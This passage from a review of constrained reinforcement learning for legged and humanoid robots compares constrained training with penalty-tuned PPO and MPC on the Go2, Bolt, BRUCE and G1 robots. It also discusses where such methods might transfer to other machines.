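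The fixed penalties did much better than no limits, but they still allowed about four times as many violations as CaT. Kordos and colleagues tried only three penalty weights, and only one produced a stable trot. A longer search might have narrowed the gap, but constraints are meant to make such searches unnecessary.

Constraints worked less well for gait style. Kordos and colleagues added constraints on how long each foot stays in the air and how many feet touch the ground, as Chane-Sane and colleagues had done. With these constraints, the simulated robot could handle only easier terrain and used about 50% more energy, even with the energy penalty in place.

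The trials on the real Go2 compared two policies trained with the same constraints, one with an added energy penalty and one without. They did not include the policies trained without CaT. In simulation, both tested policies kept violations under 1%. On the robot, over two courses of platforms and ramps, the policy with the energy penalty succeeded in nine of ten attempts, with violations around 1%. The other succeeded in three of ten and broke its limits about 15% of the time.

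The likely cause is that the second policy made the robot bound, with all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, so small timing errors mattered more. When the researchers added a 20-millisecond delay in simulation, the second policy's speed error almost tripled, while the other policy's rose by about a third.

### Two-legged robots

A robot on two legs falls more easily than one on four. Bolt, a small two-legged research robot, has no arms and stands on points instead of flat feet. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for Bolt with CaT and tested it on the real robot. They pushed the robot more than 300 times to measure how hard a push it could withstand from each direction. Adjusted for leg length, its top forward speed was close to that of a typical human walk, though it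 drifted and followed speed commands poorly. After they changed one gait constraint and retrained the policy, the robot made over 50 jumps in a row.

Bolt needed more than the constraints to walk. It collapsed at once unless the simulator accurately modelled the friction in its joints, and motor delays mattered almost as much. Roux and colleagues also take the average force on each foot, 90% of the robot's weight, as confirmation that the force limit held. But a walking robot's feet have to carry its weight on average under any controller, so the average is little guide to the peaks that cause damage.

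In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Lagrange multipliers to train BRUCE, a 70 cm humanoid, to walk under two constraints, one on energy use and one on gait symmetry. For comparison, they trained ordinary PPO with nine different weights on energy, and none produced a walk that was both energy-efficient and stable.

| Controller | Motor power in one simulator (W) | Motor power on the robot (W) |
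|---|---|---|
| Constrained RL | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| PPO with an energy penalty | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| MPC | 9.3 | 9.1 |

On the robot, constrained RL used less than half as much power on average as PPO and about a fifth as much as MPC. Each average covers ten runs of ten seconds, selected so that walking speeds were similar. Power varied a lot within each set of runs.

Huang and colleagues still had to search for a suitable energy limit. They trained policies with limits from 20 to 100 joules per 24-second episode and chose 60 as the best balance of economy and stability. Their multiplier was less sensitive to its learning rate than those in the benchmark studies. When they varied the rate a hundredfold, energy use settled near 60 joules every time.

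With more constraints, five in all, the simulated robot fell sooner and never met its limit on self-collision. Huang and colleagues partly blame the humanoid body, which has fewer stable ways to walk than a four-legged one. The body can't be the whole explanation, since Bolt is also hard to balance and CaT trained it with eleven kinds of constraint. CaT may handle many constraints more easily because it responds only to the worst violation at each step and has no separate cost predictions to learn.

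Panchal and colleagues extended CaT to make the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, move more smoothly. They set much tighter limits for the arms than for the legs, which have to react quickly to uneven ground. The termination probability also starts to rise at 70% of a limit, so the policy learns to keep a margin. On the robot, joint acceleration in the upper body was less than half that of a policy trained with smoothness penalties, but in the legs it was only 6% lower. Each figure is an average of three runs.

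In simulation, the policy with well-tuned penalties did nearly as well as the constrained policy, breaking its acceleration and action-rate limits in 0.15% to 0.31% of steps, compared with 0.10% to 0.16%. The new method also has its own settings to tune, and training collapsed when the termination probability started to rise at 50% of the limit instead of 70%.

### What the robot trials compared

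To find out whether the constraints helped, researchers have to run a similar policy without them on the same robot.

| Study | Robot | What they compared it with, on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Raibo and Mini-cheetah | Published speed of an earlier controller |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | Solo-12 | Other constrained policies |
| Roux and colleagues | Bolt | Video of an earlier controller |
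| Kordos and colleagues | Unitree Go2 | Another constrained policy |
| Huang and colleagues | BRUCE | PPO with an energy penalty, and MPC |
| Panchal and colleagues | Unitree G1 | PPO with smoothness penalties, and CaT |

Only the last two come close to a fair test. Both favour constraints, but the researchers were testing their own methods and the trials were short.

All six studies come from universities or research institutes. The companies that use RL in their walking robots may use constraints too, but the survey by Tang and colleagues doesn't record whether they do. If the simulated results for the G1 are typical, a company that has already tuned its penalties might gain little by switching to constraints. The time saved on tuning would matter more for a new robot.

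### Whether other machines share these conditions

Walking robots suit constrained training partly because they are easy to simulate in large numbers. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained their flat-ground policies in an hour on one graphics processor by running 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, for a total of about 197 million time steps, or 45 days of walking. Manufacturers also build many copies of the same robot, so one good simulator can serve all of them, whereas an industrial plant is often one of a kind.

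Torque limits also suit constrained training because an untrained robot exceeds them constantly, which gives the algorithm many more violations to learn from than a collision that happens once in 1,000 episodes. A motor can also usually survive a brief excess. Solo-12 exceeded its torque limit for about 0.3 seconds in every minute, and it would be unacceptable for a pressure vessel to exceed its pressure limit that often.

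Failures on the real robot did little harm. About 33 of the 160 attempts by the main version of CaT failed, and Roux and colleagues pushed Bolt until it fell over. They mention that the hardware is fragile, but a fall means a repair and some lost time.

A cooling plant shares some of these advantages, since slightly warm water does little harm and the plant can fall back on its old rules, but it usually lacks a good enough simulator. Luo and colleagues had none, and the detailed model at the ETA Research Factory still produced a policy that did worse on the real plant than the rules did. Constrained training looks most promising for equipment sold in large numbers, such as a standard heat pump, because one carefully tested simulator could serve every unit.

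Cars also come in large numbers, and engineers can simulate their brakes and tyres well. Other drivers are much harder to simulate, and collisions are expensive, with no average rate of them being acceptable. Robots that work near people have the same problem. The limits in these studies mainly protect the robot's own motors and shape its gait. A limit on the force a robot may apply to a person would have to hold on every contact, and training for it would need a realistic model of how people move around the robot. A separate safeguard with its own sensors is a better way to enforce that limit.
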